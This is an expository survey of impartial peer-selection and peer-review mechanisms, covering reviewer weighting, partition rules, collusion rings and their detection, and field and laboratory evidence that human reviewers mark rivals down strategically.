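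Real reviewers seem to disagree much more. Mattei and colleagues cite an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same tenth of the submissions and agreed on fewer than half of the accepted papers.

Lev and colleagues tested this kind of noise by making some reviewers rank at random. PeerNomination then selects far too few entries, because the nominations are spread across too many entries. If all the reviewers of 120 entries nominated at random, each entry would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting five nominations out of nine, and only about three would win instead of 25.

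Their remedy is to give less weight to reviewers who often disagree with others about the same entries. In the most effective version, a reviewer's weight is

(1 − d)^γ,

where d is the average difference between her nominations and those of her fellow reviewers, and γ sets how harshly the rule treats disagreement. When only a fifth of the reviewers were accurate and the rest ranked at random, this version found 2.28 times as many of the top entries as the unweighted rule. When all were accurate, it found 4 per cent fewer.

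Weighting reviewers by reliability can make manipulation possible again. Suppose Ana reviews Ben's entry harshly, and both of them review Chloe's. If Ben expects Ana to nominate Chloe, he can decline to nominate Chloe himself. Ana then looks unreliable, and her review of Ben's entry counts for less.

Lev and colleagues prevent this by dividing the authors into halves and having each half review only the other. Two people who review the same entry are then in the same half, so neither reviews the other's work. Ben can affect only the weights of people who share an entry with him, so he can't change the weight of anyone who reviews his. Their main comparison used four groups, to be fair to Exact Dollar Partition. The weighted rule might not be impartial with four groups, and it did slightly better with two.

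The weighted rule also worked well when some reviewers were contrarians, who tend to reverse the true order. When contrarians made up 40 per cent of reviewers, it selected 34 per cent more of the top entries than Exact Dollar Partition, with the same number of winners. Gaps of this size are much larger than the one place in 30 lost to impartiality, so an organiser with unreliable reviewers should probably worry about their unreliability first.

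All these simulations assume that there is one true order and that disagreement is error. Under PeerNomination, an original proposal that four of nine reviewers rank first and five rank last will lose, while one that everybody ranks second can win. Weighting the reviewers may then also penalise the four who were right. An impartial process can still favour safe work. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports that this was the main worry of Merrifield and Saari, who designed the telescope scheme behind the pilot.

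### When every student needs a grade

Peer grading can be easier than choosing winners. If students care only about their own marks and the teacher doesn't grade on a curve, the teacher can average the marks each student receives from the others. Olckers and Walsh note that this is impartial, since students can't change their own marks.

Ignoring the marks students give themselves can distort the results. Suppose Ana gives herself 9 and Ben 8, while Ben gives Ana 6 and himself 5. Both think Ana's work is one mark better. But if the teacher ignores the marks they give themselves, Ben gets 8 and Ana gets 6, because Ana marks more generously.

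When grades depend on rank, as when the top fifth of a class gets an A, a student can again raise her grade by marking others down. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (2022) describes the standard solution, a partition rule in which the teacher grades each half of the class separately. A student's grade then depends on which classmates end up in her half, which can be unfair. In the earlier example, entry 5 is the fifth best of 12 but comes last in group A, while entry 6 comes first in group C.

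Exact Dollar Partition reduces this problem when selecting winners by giving strong groups more places. To assign a full set of grades, the teacher would need a similar adjustment at every grade boundary.

Unlike most funders, teachers can also mark the work themselves. Olckers and Walsh describe a scheme in which the teacher marks a few assignments and includes them in what every student grades. The students don't know which ones the teacher has marked, so they risk being caught whenever they lie. Another scheme isn't impartial, because students who grade accurately get a higher grade themselves.

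### Ranking everyone impartially

A teacher who wants a single ranking of the whole class needs a rule under which no student can change her own chance of being in any position. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018) study such rules in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*. They had in mind author order on a paper and job applicants who rank one another, but the same problem arises when a class is graded on a curve.

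Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm show in *Impartial Rank Aggregation* that with at least four people, an impartial rule without randomness can make every position possible for each person and never lower someone's rank because a voter ranked her higher. But Kahng and colleagues note that no such rule can always place one person above another whenever everyone ranks her higher.

Randomness doesn't let an impartial rule closely match Borda scoring either. Suppose everyone, including Ana, ranks the whole group, and the rankings form a cycle that gives everyone the same score. If Ana moves herself up one place in her own ranking, she comes first overall, and if she moves herself down one place, she comes last. Under an impartial rule, her chances of getting each position must be the same in both cases. So in at least one of them, the rule has a probability of at least 1/2 of placing her about half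 the list or more away from her Borda position.

Kahng and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker. They want each person to land at or near the position that the original rule would have given her if people's opinions had been slightly different. Two of their rules achieve this for very large groups:

- **k-Partite** divides people into random groups, each of which ranks everyone. A person usually gets the exact position that one of the other groups gave her, but sometimes lands in an almost random one.
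- **Committee** draws a random committee. The other members decide roughly where each member should be, and she takes the nearest of several positions reserved for her. The committee then ranks everyone else in the remaining positions.

Neither guarantee is much use to a teacher. With g groups, k-Partite may miss its target with probability up to 4/g, and the proof uses about (n/ln n)^(1/3) groups for n people. A class of 1,000 would have five groups, so the guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 80 per cent. A million people would have 41 groups, which lowers the limit to about 10 per cent. For a class of 1,000, the guarantee for Committee keeps the chance of failure below 10 per cent only with more than 4,600 members, which is impossible because the class is too small.

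Both rules do much better in simulations than these guarantees suggest. Kahng and colleagues tested them on groups of 8 to 40 people, again with the Mallows model. They counted how many of the voters' pairwise opinions the final ranking matched, and compared this with the most that any ranking could match. With ϕ = 0.3, a random order scores about 65 per cent on this measure. Both rules came close to the maximum as the groups grew, though k-Partite's results varied much more because it places some people almost at random.

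A simpler rule also did well. Each half of the group ranks the other half, and the organiser interleaves the two lists. This rule has no comparable guarantee, because whoever comes first in a weak half always ends up first or second overall. In all these tests each person ranked the whole group, so the results don't show how well the rules would work in a class where each student reads only four or five assignments.

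Even an impartial ranking may leave reviewers some reason to lie. A reviewer can't change her own position, but she may be able to change who is above her. This matters if, for example, an employer reads down the list, because the third applicant is more likely to be hired when the first two are weak. Kahng and colleagues considered a stricter condition that would remove this incentive, but found it probably too demanding for any reasonable rule to meet.

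## Can reviewers who share papers or trade favours be kept apart?

Olckers and Walsh point out that models of peer selection describe academic reviewing only if everyone submits one paper, writes it alone and is available to review. At most conferences, people write papers together, which makes it hard to divide reviewers into groups, as a partition rule requires. Even when the organiser can divide them, two reviewers in different groups may agree to help each other.

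### How one author joins two groups

Suppose seven authors submit six papers.

| Paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben |
| 2 | Ben, Chloe |
| 3 | Ana, Chloe, Gus |
| 4 | Dev, Eli, Gus |
| 5 | Eli, Fay |
| 6 | Dev, Fay, Gus |

A partition rule must keep every reviewer in the same group as all her papers. Without Gus, there would be two groups: Ana, Ben and Chloe with papers 1 to 3, and Dev, Eli and Fay with papers 4 to 6. But Gus has papers in both, so everyone ends up in one group, with nobody outside it to review the papers. Chains of authorship then join all the people and papers, which means the authorship graph has a single connected component.

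If Gus doesn't review, the two groups can review each other's papers, and each paper still gets three reviews. Gus has papers in both groups, but he can't help them because he sends no reports. The drawback is that the most productive author does no reviewing.

### Dividing a real conference

Xu and colleagues built a rule called Divide-and-Rank on this idea:

1. Find the connected components of the authorship graph, or of a wider graph of conflicts of interest.
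2. Combine whole components into two sides of roughly equal size.
3. Have each side review the other side's papers, using any standard method of matching reviewers to papers.
4. Rank each side's papers separately.
5. Merge the two rankings, with the positions for each side fixed in advance.

If each reviewer can read at most six papers and each paper needs three reviews, each side must have at least half as many reviewers as the other side has papers. The rule is then impartial, because only people on the other side can affect how a reviewer's own papers rank.

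It also respects broad agreement, a property that Xu and colleagues call group unanimity. Suppose the papers can be split into a better set and a worse set, so that every reviewer who read papers from both ranked those from the better set higher. Then, if any reviewer read two papers from different sets, the final ranking places the one from the better set higher. To achieve this in step 4, the organiser draws an arrow from each paper to the next one in each reviewer's ranking. Papers on a loop of arrows form a cluster, and the clusters are ranked in the order of the arrows. Within a cluster, she can order the papers by average score or any other method.

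Even if all the reviewers are honest, most conferences cannot meet the stronger requirement that one paper rank above another whenever everyone who read both prefers it. Suppose Ana reads papers 4 and 5 and prefers 4, Ben reads 5 and 6 and prefers 5, and Chloe reads 6 and 4 and prefers 6. No ranking can agree with all three. To avoid such loops, many reviewers would have to read the same sets of papers as each other. With 911 papers and six per reviewer, there could be at most 182 different sets.

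If every reviewer reads every paper, Borda scoring meets this stronger condition. But Xu and colleagues proved that no rule can meet it and also leave every reviewer at least one paper whose position she can't change. They suspect that group unanimity and impartiality conflict whenever the reviews link all the papers together, as they do at most conferences, but they proved this only for a small example with three reviewers. If they are right, the organiser has to keep the two sides' papers separate.

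Fixed positions in step 5 can be unfair if one side has stronger papers. Xu and colleagues bound the error, assuming that quality is unrelated to co-authorship and that each side's ranking is correct. For two equal sides, the bound implies that with 95 per cent probability no paper is more than about 280 places from its true position among 911 papers, or about 1,000 places among 10,000. The guarantee is loose for a medium-sized conference, but the maximum error shrinks relative to the number of papers as conferences grow.

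### How connected are real authors?

Xu and colleagues examined two years of submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference.

| | ICLR 2017 | ICLR 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 489 | 911 |
| Authors | 1,417 | 2,428 |
| Connected components | 253 | 465 |
| Largest component | 133 papers, 371 authors | 274 papers, 757 authors |
| Second-largest component | 20 papers, 65 authors | 11 papers, 30 authors |

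The largest component had 27 per cent of the papers in the first year and 30 per cent in the second, so a roughly even split was possible in both years. But a component that large probably covers whole specialisms, and its members can't review one another. Excusing the authors with the most papers from reviewing breaks it up quickly, as the 2017 data show.

| Authors excused | Papers in largest component | Authors in largest component |
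|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 371 |
| 10 | 110 | 304 |
| 20 | 74 | 205 |
| 50 | 18 | 55 |
| 100 | 8 | 28 |

Fifty authors are only 3.5 per cent of the total, but these figures include no conflicts other than authorship. If the organiser also counted shared institutions, one large university could link dozens of components together.

### What the split costs in expertise

Conferences usually measure how well a reviewer suits a paper by a similarity score, which may compare the paper's text with the reviewer's own publications. They then choose the assignment with the highest total similarity. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* asks how much of this total a partition rule has to give up. In its basic model, each person has one paper, and the organiser maximises

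∑ sᵢⱼ over all assigned pairs (i, j),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between reviewer i and person j's paper. Everyone gives and receives k reviews, and i and j must be on different sides.

Splitting at random into halves keeps, on average, at least half of the best possible total. No method can guarantee more than (k + 1)/(2k + 1) of it, where k is the number of reviews per paper. That limit is 2/3 for one review and 4/7 for three. With one review per paper, suppose Ana is the only expert on Ben's paper, Ben on Chloe's and Chloe on Ana's. At least two of them must be on the same side, so at most two of the three expert reviews are possible. A fast method reaches the limit when the numbers divide evenly. But finding the best split for a particular conference is NP-hard when k is 2 or more, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

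Using more groups can eliminate the loss. In the best assignment, each person is linked to at most 2k others, the k whose papers she reviews and the k who review hers, so 2k + 1 groups are always enough to separate every linked pair. With three reviews per paper, that means seven groups. Each group would have its own ranking, so whether a paper is selected would depend more on which group it was in.

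With three reviews per paper and at most six per reviewer, the losses on the real authorship graph of ICLR 2018 were much smaller than the worst case.

| How the organiser forms the two sides | Similarity lost |
|---|---|
| Random halves of the components | 16.8% |
| Method designed to preserve similarity | 11.7% |
| The same, without the 53 reviewers who had more than three papers | 8.9% |

Xu and colleagues lost about 11 per cent on the same data by taking any workable split, so the more careful method gained nothing by itself. Excusing 53 people, however, made a clear difference, and also reduced the gap in size between the two sides from 109 papers to one. The two sides had similar review scores and shares of accepted papers, which suggests that ranking them separately would have done little harm that year.

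The data don't show who the reviewers were, so both studies treated every author as a reviewer. Text matching is only a rough guide to expertise, so losing 9 per cent of similarity doesn't mean that reviews are 9 per cent worse. Individual papers can also be seriously harmed even when the total falls only slightly. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* proves that in some cases every two-way split leaves some paper with no suitable reviewer, although an unrestricted assignment would have given every paper one.

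### Favours across the divide

Suppose Gus stays out of the reviewing and each side of the six-paper example has one winner. The honest scores from Ana, Ben and Chloe are 6, 7 and 7 for Dev's paper 4, and 8, 7 and 7 for paper 5. If Ana gives paper 4 a 9 instead of a 6, its average rises from 6.67 to 7.67 and it beats paper 5, which has 7.33. Dev can do the same for Ana's paper 1 on the other side, so the two can trade favours even though neither can affect the result for their own paper.

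Impartiality even makes trading favours less risky. A partition rule ensures that Ana's generous score for Dev's paper can't push her own below the cut-off, as it might under an ordinary rule.

The organiser has to control who reviews whom, because a better selection rule won't solve the problem. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that stops any two people from gaining by working together can do little better than drawing lots.

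A collusion ring is a group of reviewers who coordinate in this way. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) notes that a ring needs several people to cooperate, whereas anyone can mark down a competitor alone. Rings are known to exist. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, quote a report that investigators in one computing community found reviewers and authors pushing for each other's papers through the bidding system, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to read.

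It isn't obvious why reviewers would keep a promise to trade favourable reviews. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models two strangers, say Ana and Dev, who make such an agreement. Ana's review of Dev's paper can't change his review of hers. A dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, so she does better to be honest whatever Dev does. The same is true for Dev, so if they deal only once, the agreement fails however much each wants a good review.

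Repetition can sustain it, because authors see the reviews of their own papers and there is another deadline a few months later. Take a simple case where the two always review each other and one broken promise ends the arrangement. Let b be the value of a favourable review, c the cost of writing one, and δ the weight each person puts on the next conference relative to this one. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

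δ ≥ c/b.

If the benefit b of receiving a favourable review is five times the burden c of writing one, δ needs to be only 0.2. A greater risk of punishment raises c, and once c exceeds b, the deal cannot last, however patient the reviewers are.

In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 papers by honest authors but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so an organiser who looked only at overall quality would not notice it.

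### No reciprocal pairs and no short cycles

The simplest defence is to make sure that no two people review each other's papers. Two people who do so form the shortest kind of review cycle, a chain in which each person reviews a paper by the next and the last reviews a paper by the first. In *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021) measured how often the usual assignment method creates such cycles. They took samples from the ICLR 2018 data with half as many reviewers as papers, so each person had to review six papers.

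| In a cycle of at most | Reviewers, 150 papers | Reviewers, 900 papers | Papers, 900 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 3 people | 58% | 41% | 20% |
| 4 people | 76% | 55% | 27% |

These review cycles are opportunities for collusion, but most of the people in them are probably honest. Pairs who review each other's papers are common because people who work on the same topic are well matched as reviewers. Adding authors to the reviewer pool doesn't help, because although each reviewer becomes less likely to be in a cycle, a larger share of papers end up in one.

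Even preventing pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers is NP-hard in general, but it is easy in practice. Boehmer and colleagues use a fast method that repeatedly adds the best remaining match that doesn't close a short cycle, and swaps reviewers when it gets stuck. It found a valid assignment in every test. They also proved that a conference the size of AAAI 2022, an artificial intelligence meeting with 9,251 submissions, can always avoid such pairs under realistic limits on authors, papers and conflicts of interest.

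Keeping reviewers from reviewing each other's papers only slightly reduces how well reviewers are matched to papers. The best assignment without these reciprocal pairs lost at most 0.8 per cent of total similarity on average. The fast method lost a little over 3 per cent, whether it excluded only pairs or all cycles of up to four people. At AAAI 2021, avoiding reciprocal pairs reduced similarity by only 0.01 per cent, according to *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022).

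This defence combines well with a partition into two sides. Every review crosses from one side to the other, so any cycle must contain an even number of people. If the organiser also forbids reciprocal pairs, the shortest possible cycle has four people.

However, a ban on cycles covers only one conference, so people can repay a favour at another. It also doesn't stop a reviewer from trying to get a rival's paper rejected, since that requires no partner.

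### Assigning reviewers partly by chance

Jecmen and colleagues limit how sure anyone can be of getting a particular paper. Their method addresses both favours and attacks on rivals, and the organiser doesn't need to know who is friend or enemy. She sets a cap Q on the probability of each pairing of reviewer r and paper p, and chooses the probabilities F that maximise

∑ Sᵣₚ · Fᵣₚ, with Fᵣₚ ≤ Qᵣₚ for every r and p,

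where S is similarity and the usual limits on workload apply. She then draws an assignment that gives each pairing exactly its chosen probability. For example, if Ana and Ben each have a 1/2 chance of getting paper 5 and a 1/2 chance of getting paper 6, a single coin toss decides who gets which, so that neither paper goes without a reviewer. For a whole conference, the method repeatedly finds loops of undecided pairings like this one and settles at least part of each by chance.

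Without such a cap, bids have a lot of influence. In a simulation with the ICLR 2018 data, the reviewer with the eighth-highest similarity to a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee it by bidding. Capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50 per cent, whatever they bid, kept 90.8 per cent of the best possible similarity. Under that cap, two reviewers who wanted to review each other's papers would both succeed at most one time in four, if the two assignments were independent.

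The organiser can set lower caps where she sees more risk, such as between people who have written papers together. She can also keep close associates off the same paper, because two dishonest reviewers out of three can outvote the honest one. When Jecmen and colleagues divided the reviewers into groups of 15 to represent institutions and allowed only one from each group per paper, similarity fell no further. But they formed the groups at random, and real colleagues often share a specialism, so separating them may reduce similarity more.

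Xing and Brian add that chance makes a deal harder to enforce. If Dev isn't assigned Ana's paper, she can't tell whether he broke his promise or was unlucky, so she doesn't know whether to punish him. But randomised assignment doesn't stop colluders who are still assigned each other's papers, as Jecmen and colleagues acknowledge. Current research on assignment still includes the approach, for example in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026).

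| Measure | What it prevents | Similarity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides that review each other | affecting one's own papers | about 11%, or 9% without the most prolific reviewers |
| No reciprocal pairs | a direct exchange of reviews | at most 0.8% on average |
| No cycles of up to four people | exchanges within small rings | about 3.3% |
| 50% cap on each pairing | being sure of reviewing a particular paper | 9.2% |

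These losses come from separate tests with different numbers of reviewers, so an organiser who combines the measures can't simply add the losses together. But the loss from banning reciprocal pairs is so small that there is hardly any reason not to ban them.

### Removing a suspected group's reviews

*CABAL* (2026), a simulation study of collusive bidding, recommends using defences before or during reviewer assignment instead of relying only on spotting odd-looking reviews afterwards. An organiser may still want to check whether a collusion ring got through.

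Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, do this by deleting all the reviews that a suspected group wrote and recalculating the results. The idea comes from a type of auction that measures each bidder's influence by comparing the outcome with and without her. They use three tests:

- **Promotion:** how many of the accepted places the group's own papers lose when its reviews disappear.
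- **Suppression:** how much other people's average scores rise.
- **Disagreement:** how widely the scores for the group's own papers vary.

The organiser repeats each test on 200 random groups of the same size. She flags the suspected group only if

(1 + number of random groups that score at least as high) / 201 < 0.01,

which means that at most one of the 200 may match it.

The main data are 2,594 submissions to ICLR 2021 with 10,022 reviews. The conference doesn't publish who reviewed what, so Rabinovitz and colleagues treated each submission as one reviewer and assigned the reviews at random. They picked groups of 2 to 150 reviewers and changed their scores to imitate seven kinds of collusion. Members of a group were 2.5 times as likely as other reviewers to get one another's papers.

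Together, the three tests almost always detected colluding groups of about 20. Single tests generally needed groups of about 50 to do as well, and the disagreement test needed at least 80 and caught only the most blatant collusion. In a smaller dataset with 136 reviewers, the combined tests caught most kinds of collusion in groups of about 25. The method therefore works much better against organised rings than against private deals between two people. For those, the organiser still has to rely on how papers are assigned to reviewers.

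Each of the three tests raised a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. An organiser who acts whenever any of them is positive could face a false-alarm rate of up to 3 per cent.

Finding a ring is harder when nobody is under suspicion. There are too many possible groups to check them all, so Rabinovitz and colleagues first sort reviewers by research interests and institution. They then add and remove people to find the most suspicious group under each test. In trials with 6,385 reviewers and one hidden ring, they compared three ways of combining the results.

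| People on the list | Share of the ring found | Share of the list who are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in at least one of the three groups | about 80% | about 55% |
| Anyone in at least two | about 20% | over 90% for larger rings |
| Only people in all three | low, because the list had fewer than 15 names | varied widely |

For a ring of 100, the first list would have about 145 names, 65 of them innocent. The second would have about 22, perhaps two of them innocent. When there was no hidden ring, the search found no significant group.

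These rates may not hold for real rings. Nobody knows how closely the simulated rings resemble them, because real conference data don't label who colluded. The simulated rings consisted of people with similar interests, which is what the search looks for, and they used the most blatant kind of collusion. The original ICLR reviews, which served as the honest baseline, may also contain some real collusion.

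The false-alarm rate is also limited because it describes random groups of reviewers. Specialists in one field may share unusually strict standards, which the suppression test could mistake for sabotage. Similarly, *CABAL* warns that reciprocal bids don't prove a deal, because people with the same expertise naturally ask for each other's papers. It suggests comparing the bids with what the reviewers' expertise would predict, then checking whether they led to reciprocal assignments and unusual scores. Even then, it treats a match as a reason to investigate further, not as direct evidence of misconduct.

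## Do people mark rivals down when it helps them?

Impartial rules lose some accuracy even when every reviewer is honest, so an organiser needs to know how dishonest reviewers are without such rules. She can't learn this from a low score alone. If Ana gives Ben's entry a 4, she may be trying to beat him, or she may be a harsh marker, have skimmed the entry, or honestly think little of it. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing Ana's score with other scores.

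| Why Ana's score is low | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Strategy | She gives higher scores to similar entries when she isn't competing with them |
| Harshness | She gives everyone low scores, whether or not she is competing |
| Low effort | Her scores have little to do with quality and help her rivals as often as they hurt them |
| Honest disagreement | She would give the same score with nothing at stake |

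### Competition in the laboratory

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) varied how participants were paid. In each round, 144 participants drew images on a computer, submitted them to an exhibition of their choice and scored three other people's images from 0 to 10. Reviewers and artists didn't know each other's identities. In one version, every exhibited image earned a fixed reward. In the other, the artists whose images were exhibited shared the reward, so each earned less when others succeeded.

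Olckers and Walsh report that when artists shared the reward, reviewers gave lower scores to images competing for the same exhibition than to other images. When rewards were fixed, they scored the two groups about equally. General harshness would not explain this difference. Reviewers also agreed with one another less under competition. The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* reports that 620 outside raters judged the images independently. By their ratings, competition led reviewers to reject many more good images, while reviewers without competition accepted more poor ones.

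The main weakness is the setting. Participants had no careers or reputations to protect, and people may disagree about a drawing more than about a research proposal.

Olckers and Walsh also describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2010) in which 224 students printed letters and addressed envelopes. Each student then counted the letters that seven others had finished and rated the quality of their work. When these reports decided who got a bonus, students undercounted their rivals' letters and gave their work lower quality ratings. They marked rivals down more through the quality ratings, where a lie is harder to prove. This suggests that an organiser should ask for facts she can check where possible, although most of what a reviewer judges can't be checked in this way.

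### Designers who rate one another

The largest study uses data from Threadless, a website that holds weekly T-shirt design contests. Members rate the designs anonymously from zero to five stars, and the company picks a few winners from the best-rated. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analysed 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to 154,000 designs over ten years.

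Designers don't enter every week, so Riedl and colleagues could compare the ratings each designer gave in weeks when she entered and in weeks when she didn't. This accounts for some designers rating more harshly than others. They could also compare the ratings each design received from competitors and from designers who hadn't entered that week, which accounts for some designs being better than others.

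On average, competitors were slightly kinder than outsiders. They were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a design zero stars. But this average hides a difference between weak and strong designers. If skill is the average rating of a person's earlier designs, competing changes the chance that she gives a particular design zero stars by about

−0.071 + 0.012 · (her skill) + 0.019 · (the other designer's skill).

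| Skill of both designers | Change in the chance of a zero-star rating |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 points lower |
| 2.3 (about average) | none |
| 2.9 | 1.9 points higher |
| 3.5 | 3.8 points higher |

Strong designers therefore mark down other strong designers, who are their real rivals, and are lenient with those who can't beat them. When both designers are among the very best, the estimated effect reaches about six points, but this estimate is based on little data because few designers are that good.

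Better evidence about motive comes from 2005, when Threadless raised its prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning. Competing made designers 3.7 percentage points less likely to give zero stars in the six months before the change, but only 1.5 points less likely in the six months after. The larger prize removed more than half of their leniency, although the average competitor was still kinder than an outsider. Designs improved after the change, so falling quality can't explain the extra zeros. However, Threadless also changed one of its voting rules that year, which may have affected ratings.

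Threadless began to remove a design early if its average was below 1.5 stars after 100 ratings. Designers could rate their own work, and 97 per cent of those who did gave it five stars. After the rule change they cast these votes much earlier, on average a quarter of the way through a design's ratings instead of nearly halfway. A wish to avoid early removal explains the change in timing. Honest pride doesn't, though it could explain the five-star ratings.

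Small distortions can change which design comes first when scores are close. Riedl and colleagues estimate that, without strategic zeros, a different design would have come first in 12 per cent of all contests and a quarter of close ones. Removing designers' votes for themselves would have changed first place in only 1.4 per cent, so a ban on self-scoring would have helped less than preventing strategic zeros.

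Being marked down also affects who keeps competing. Designers in the least skilled fifth were about 16 per cent less likely to enter the next contest if they had suffered one standard deviation more sabotage, while those in the most skilled fifth were about 12 per cent more likely to enter. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers find fierce competition engaging.

Competitors gave more zeros than expected, but the data can't show which ones were dishonest. The estimates are also limited because they assume outsiders rate honestly and because designers chose which entries to rate.

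### A promotion at stake

Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, found a similar mixture of strictness and generosity at a professional services firm in China. Each year, employees rated everyone in their department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to be rated in the top half of her rank and meet objective requirements such as experience and academic qualifications. The data cover 153 employees and 7,778 ratings over five years.

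Employees compete for promotion mostly with colleagues of the same rank. Huang and colleagues' estimates imply the following differences in ratings. The baseline is the rating that someone of another rank gives an employee who doesn't meet the objective requirements.

| Employee being rated | Rated by other ranks | Rated by the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't meet the requirements | 0 | +0.44 |
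| Meets the requirements | +0.17 | +0.11 |

Once an employee meets the requirements, people of other ranks rate her higher, but colleagues of her own rank rate her lower. Huang and colleagues describe this as marking down qualified rivals. However, the right-hand column shows that both groups rate qualified employees almost the same, and that most of the gap comes from same-rank colleagues being generous to unqualified employees. Huang and colleagues suggest that this generosity may disguise strategy, and it also lowers qualified rivals relative to unqualified ones. But it could equally be sympathy for colleagues who are struggling.

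Department heads, who had less reason to be strategic, agreed much more closely with the ratings employees received from colleagues of other ranks (a correlation of 0.83) than with those from colleagues of the same rank (0.52). Even so, the bias had little effect on the overall ratings, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the average from other ranks, probably because same-rank colleagues gave only a minority of the ratings.

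This study is weaker than the Threadless one because the stakes didn't change while people were rating, and the analysis doesn't adjust for how harsh each rater was. Colleagues of the same rank may also see different sides of a person's work.

### Students who were free to cheat

Cheating is harder when reviewers submit rankings instead of scores, because a reviewer has to put somebody first, and moving one rival down moves another up. With scores, she can give everyone the minimum.

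In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) asked 55 students on a graduate artificial intelligence course to play a game in which the goal was to cheat. Each game had 20 players with values from 1 to 20. Each player knew her own value and those of four others, whom she had to rank. Borda scoring combined the rankings. The students played four rounds against computer players that always ranked honestly, then a fifth against one another.

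At first, half of the students whose strategy was clear reversed the true order. This gains nothing on average, because it helps strong players but hurts weak ones, whose closest rivals are also near the bottom and move up. With feedback, almost all of them switched to ranking people by distance from their own value, with the closest rivals last. For example, if Ana's value is 10 and she ranks players with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2, the honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2, and the order by distance is 2, 16, 7, 12. Ranking by distance helps a player whatever her own value, as long as the others are honest.

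Stelmakh and colleagues told the students to cheat because many would have been honest in a real course. The experiment therefore shows how people cheat, but not how often they would without being told to. Real reviewers would also find it harder to identify their closest rivals, because they don't know the exact quality of every entry, including their own.

### A test for strategic rankings

Stelmakh and colleagues used these rankings to try out a statistical test. It looks for a link between how people rank others and what would help their own work:

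1. For each reviewer, find the final position of her own entry. Subtract the average position it would have had if she had ranked her assigned entries at random.
2. Add up these differences for all reviewers. Position 1 is best, so a negative total means that people's rankings helped their own entries.
3. Pretend that each reviewer wrote a different entry, chosen at random from those she didn't review, and calculate the total again. Do this 100 times.
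4. Conclude that there was strategic ranking if at most five of the 100 totals are as low as the real one.

In symbols, the total is

τ = ∑ᵢ (Λᵢ(πᵢ) − E[Λᵢ(random ranking)]),

where πᵢ is reviewer i's ranking, Λᵢ is the final position of her entry, and E is the average.

Step 3 separates strategy from the other explanations. An honest reviewer would rank the same entries the same way whichever one was hers, so if reviewers are honest, the real total should look like the pretend ones. Careless rankings help a reviewer's own entry no more than anyone else's. A harsh reviewer can't mark every entry down, because a ranking only puts the entries in order.

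This reasoning assumes that the organiser assigns entries at random, apart from conflicts of interest, and that honest reviewers' errors do not depend on their own work. Under these assumptions, the test wrongly flags an honest group at most 5 per cent of the time. In a class, the second assumption may fail because students who do better work also tend to grade more accurately, but the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent in simulations of this. The assumptions are harder to meet at a conference, where organisers match papers to experts and an author may honestly think little of an approach that competes with her own. The test could wrongly count that opinion as strategy.

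The test works much better if the organiser also has impartial rankings, such as a teacher's. The organiser can then check whether each student's ranking would have helped her if everyone else had ranked honestly. Stelmakh and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 random selections of 20 students.

| Round | Reversed the order | Ranked by distance | Detected with impartial rankings | Detected without them |
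|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 33% | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 3% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 6% | 78% | 9% | 8% |

Without impartial rankings, the test missed nearly everyone in round 4, although almost all of them were cheating in the same way. The test detects only lies that succeed, and ranking by distance may not work when everyone does it. The poor result in round 5 seems due to an unlucky assignment of players. When Stelmakh and colleagues simulated the same mix of strategies with 1,000 other assignments, the version with impartial rankings again did well.

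A teacher can therefore use the test by marking the work herself, but peer grading is meant to spare her that effort. She could instead combine results from several years of a course. Either way, the test describes the group as a whole and can't identify individual cheats. Its best use is probably to help an organiser decide whether she needs an impartial rule.

### Favours among Indian entrepreneurs

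People may also lie to help others, as in an experiment in Maharashtra where entrepreneurs predicted which of their neighbours would earn the most from extra capital. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022, *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*) studied 1,345 small-business owners in the city of Amravati, then gave US$100 grants to a random third of them to compare the predictions with what the money earned.

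The neighbours' predictions were very informative. The average owner earned a return of 9.4 per cent a month on the extra capital, while those ranked in the top third earned between 24 and 30 per cent. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, giving the grants to the owners with the best community reports would have more than tripled the growth that random grants produced.

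To test honesty, Rigol, Hussam and Roth told half of the owners that their rankings would influence who received a grant. According to an early draft of their paper, this reduced the accuracy of the rankings by a third. Owners moved their friends and relatives up, as they did to some extent even when no grant depended on the rankings. Because the researchers varied the stakes at random, neither harshness nor honest disagreement can explain the difference.

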